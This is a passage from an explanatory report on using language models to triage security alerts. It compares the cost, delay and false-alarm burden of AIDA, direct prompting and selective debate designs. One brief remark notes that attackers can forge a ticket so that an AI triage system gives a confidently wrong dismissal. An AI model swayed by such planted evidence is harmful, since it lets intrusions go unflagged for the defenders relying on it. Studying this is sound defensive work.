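The next table applies list prices to the two worked examples and to AIDA's token count. Tsegai and colleagues don't publish how many of AIDA's tokens the models read and how many they wrote, so the last column gives a range, from the cost if the models only read to the cost if they only wrote. The real cost is probably nearer the lower end, because investigators read much more than they write.

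| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | One answer | Debate | AIDA's tokens, per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0008 | $0.008 | $0.003–0.017 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.015 | $0.15 | $0.07–0.34 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.06 | $0.61 | $0.27–1.36 |

The prices come from Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) for Luna, Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) for the two GPT-6.2 models, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) for Fable. Nobody has published AIDA's miss rate with any of these models. Fable always reasons before it answers, according to TecAdmin, so it would probably produce more tokens than GPT-4.1 did.

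These figures will soon be out of date. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 per million tokens read in June 2026 and $0.20 from the end of July. Its successor launched in September at $0.10, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, but 36% less per task on the general benchmark that Mynavi News cites.

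Providers also charge less for text they have recently processed and stored (cached input). For GPT-6.2 Astra, the price falls from $8 to $0.40 per million tokens. In the debate example, the instances read the same 5,000-token prompt nine times. If eight of those readings used a stored copy, the debate would cost $0.31 instead of $0.61, and written tokens would account for more than half of that. The next way to save would be to shorten the answers. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) found that pruning a debate saved little by itself, so it also shortened the answers in the first two rounds.

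A cheaper model may be good enough. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested models on eight questions about each incident. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 94% recall at an estimated $0.12 per analysis, and DeepSeek V3 reached 89% at $0.008. If a person had to handle every missed item, saving about 11 cents per analysis would not be worthwhile. With thousands of routine alerts, the saving could pay for a second search on each one.

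### Delay

AIDA took 12.7 seconds per alert on average. If 10,000 alerts arrived in a day, processing them one after another would take about 35 hours, so the system would have to work on at least two at a time. This is easy because the alerts don't depend on each other.

The delay in handling one alert depends on how many steps must run one after another. Debaters can write at the same time, but each round starts only after the previous one ends, so a debate with two revision rounds takes about as long as three answers in a row, however many instances take part. The cells of a matrix can all be filled in at once. Searches usually run one at a time because the investigator chooses each one after reading the last result.

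Model choice can matter more than method. In the incident analysis test, GPT-4o took 19 seconds per scenario, with a recall of only 69%, and Claude Sonnet 4 took 100 seconds. Two models run on the researchers' own hardware, which avoids per-token fees, took 3.3 and 6.3 minutes.

All of these delays are short compared with the wait for a person to review an alert. If the finance alert goes to an analyst at 02:13 and forty others are ahead of it, a few extra seconds of debate make little difference. A procedure that escalates too many alerts lengthens that queue, so it can delay the response to a real attack more than the computing time does.

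### A day of 10,000 alerts

Suppose a large organisation receives 10,000 alerts in a day and 10 of them come from attacks. The table applies the error rates that Direct-Prompt and AIDA had in ALERT-BENCH to this example. These results are calculated, and nobody has measured them in a working centre.

| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated (of 10) | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| False alarms | 10 | 117 |
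| Real attacks among escalations | 1 in 2.6 | 1 in 13 |
| Analyst hours at 75 minutes each | 20 | 159 |
| Computing at the study's prices | $160 | $1,090 |

In the test, 95% of AIDA's escalations were real attacks, compared with 8% on this day, when attacks are much rarer. AIDA still removes nearly 99% of the alerts from the analysts' queue, but reviewing the rest would take 20 people a full working day. At an assumed $50 an hour, their time would cost about $7,900, seven times as much as the computing.

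AIDA catches 3.7 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt but raises 107 more false alarms, or about 29 for each extra attack alert. AIDA is clearly better if a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but if it is only 20 times as bad, Direct-Prompt is the better choice on this day, even though AIDA did much better in the benchmark. A team therefore has to decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm before it can choose between the two systems.

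Live rates will differ from these for several reasons. Direct-Prompt's false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm. AIDA's is based on 12, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 200 a day, and in its second scenario the rate was only about half as high. Three detection rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts in the benchmark, while a real company has a wider mix of them, including alerts from administrators doing unusual things at night. The miss rates are based almost entirely on noisy scanning, so they would probably be higher for an intruder with a stolen password and a forged ticket.

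A low share of real attacks also affects the people who read the escalations. In the laboratory experiment on false alarms, a 12% share made participants miss more threats, and the share here is lower, at one in 13 (about 8%).

### Spending less

Most ways of reducing the cost run a cheap first pass on every alert and the full procedure on only some of them. If the first pass costs *C*₁, the rest of the procedure costs *C*₂, and a share *q* of alerts goes through both, the average cost per alert is *C*₁ + *q* × *C*₂. A lower *q* saves more, but the risk of error depends on which alerts the first pass settles alone.

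#### Only before one kind of verdict

Using the challenger only on dismissals, where a mistake does the most harm, saves almost nothing because nearly every alert is dismissed. On the invented day, AIDA's strategist would dismiss about 9,570 of the 10,000 alerts.

The published results suggest the opposite. In the main test AIDA's judge reversed only escalations, so a team that called the challenger and the judge only before an escalation would have got the same verdicts on the 1,247 alerts. On the invented day, they would review about 430 alerts, and average token use would fall from about 37,000 to 8,000. This is calculated from one model's results, and a better challenger might catch wrong dismissals too. But AIDA's challenger can't search, so the team would probably miss fewer attacks if it used the saved tokens for another search before each dismissal, such as looking for the ticket's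 second approval.

#### Only for important machines

A team could also apply the full procedure only to computers that hold valuable data, such as the one in finance, though none of the studies here measured this. The closing rule allows a more gradual version, in which the threshold for dismissing an alert depends on the computer. If a missed attack is as bad as 100 false alarms on the finance computer and 20 on an ordinary laptop, the investigator may dismiss an alert at a 4.8% probability of attack on the laptop but only below 1% on the finance computer. Intruders often enter through an ordinary machine and move on from there, so a team that barely checks its laptops gives them time to reach the finance department.

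#### Only when answers disagree

The five standard designs disagreed on 310 of the 1,247 alerts, about a quarter. At the benchmark's rates, they would disagree on about 14% of alerts on the invented day. But running all five to find the disagreements is inefficient, since three of them alone use about 66,500 tokens, almost twice as many as AIDA. Disagreement between two first passes that use few tokens would be a more sensible trigger, though two passes would disagree less often and so miss more shared mistakes.

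#### Only when the model is unsure

The best measurements of selective debate come from exam questions. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) found that debate used four to six times as many tokens as one step-by-step answer and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 5.3 points. On MMLU, debate corrected 6.9% of the answers, turned 4.2% from right to wrong, and did not change whether the other 89% were correct.

Fan and colleagues' system asks one model for an answer, a case against it and a confidence in each. A small classifier then checks for signs of hesitation, such as hedging words, and decides whether to hold a debate. This used up to 92% fewer tokens than debating every question. They built the classifier rather than rely on confidence alone because the model often reported high confidence in wrong answers, sometimes higher than in correct ones.

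Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) had more success with a narrower measure in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. They checked the probability the model gave each token of its final answer, and added a second instance of the model if any probability was low. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
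|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate of three | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Second instance only when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |

The gain in accuracy depends on the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, the four methods scored within 1.2 points of each other, but the selective method still used a ninth as many tokens as the debate.

A trigger of this kind can't help when the model is confidently wrong. Pooled over both models, 14.5% of the answers in which every token had a probability of at least 0.99 were incorrect. In triage, a forged ticket is meant to produce a confident wrong answer. Confidence is a reasonable way to decide when to hold a debate, but a check on who controls the evidence should run however confident the model is.

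### Costs that don't appear on the bill

Each method also produces text that somebody has to read. In Roberts's program, an analyst receives the matrix as a spreadsheet, adds missing evidence, adjusts the scores and makes the decision. Spending ten minutes on each of the 127 daily escalations would take about 21 hours. An analyst with less time will probably read the conclusion and skip the cells.

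Long explanations can do harm because they look careful whether or not anyone has checked them. AIDA gives analysts its whole ledger, but Tsegai and colleagues leave for future work how this affects analysts' effort or their willingness to overrule the system. Most of the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues rejected language models for core decisions such as incident analysis, yet they also described competitive pressure that left them little choice about adopting the technology. A team under that pressure can easily drop the analysts' checks and count the time as saved. A short note naming and linking to the one record the verdict depends on would be quicker to read and make the verdict easier to check.

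Dismissed alerts are even harder to check. On the invented day, AIDA would dismiss about 9,870 alerts and miss an attack alert roughly every three days. An analyst reading dismissals at random would have to read about 32,000 to find one missed attack. Analysts can estimate the miss rate with much less work by planting known attacks among the alerts, but someone has to design those attacks and keep them realistic.

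The team has to repeat that work whenever it changes the model, because AIDA's miss rate ranged from 0% to 91% depending on which model filled its roles. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, is guaranteed to remain available for only one year.
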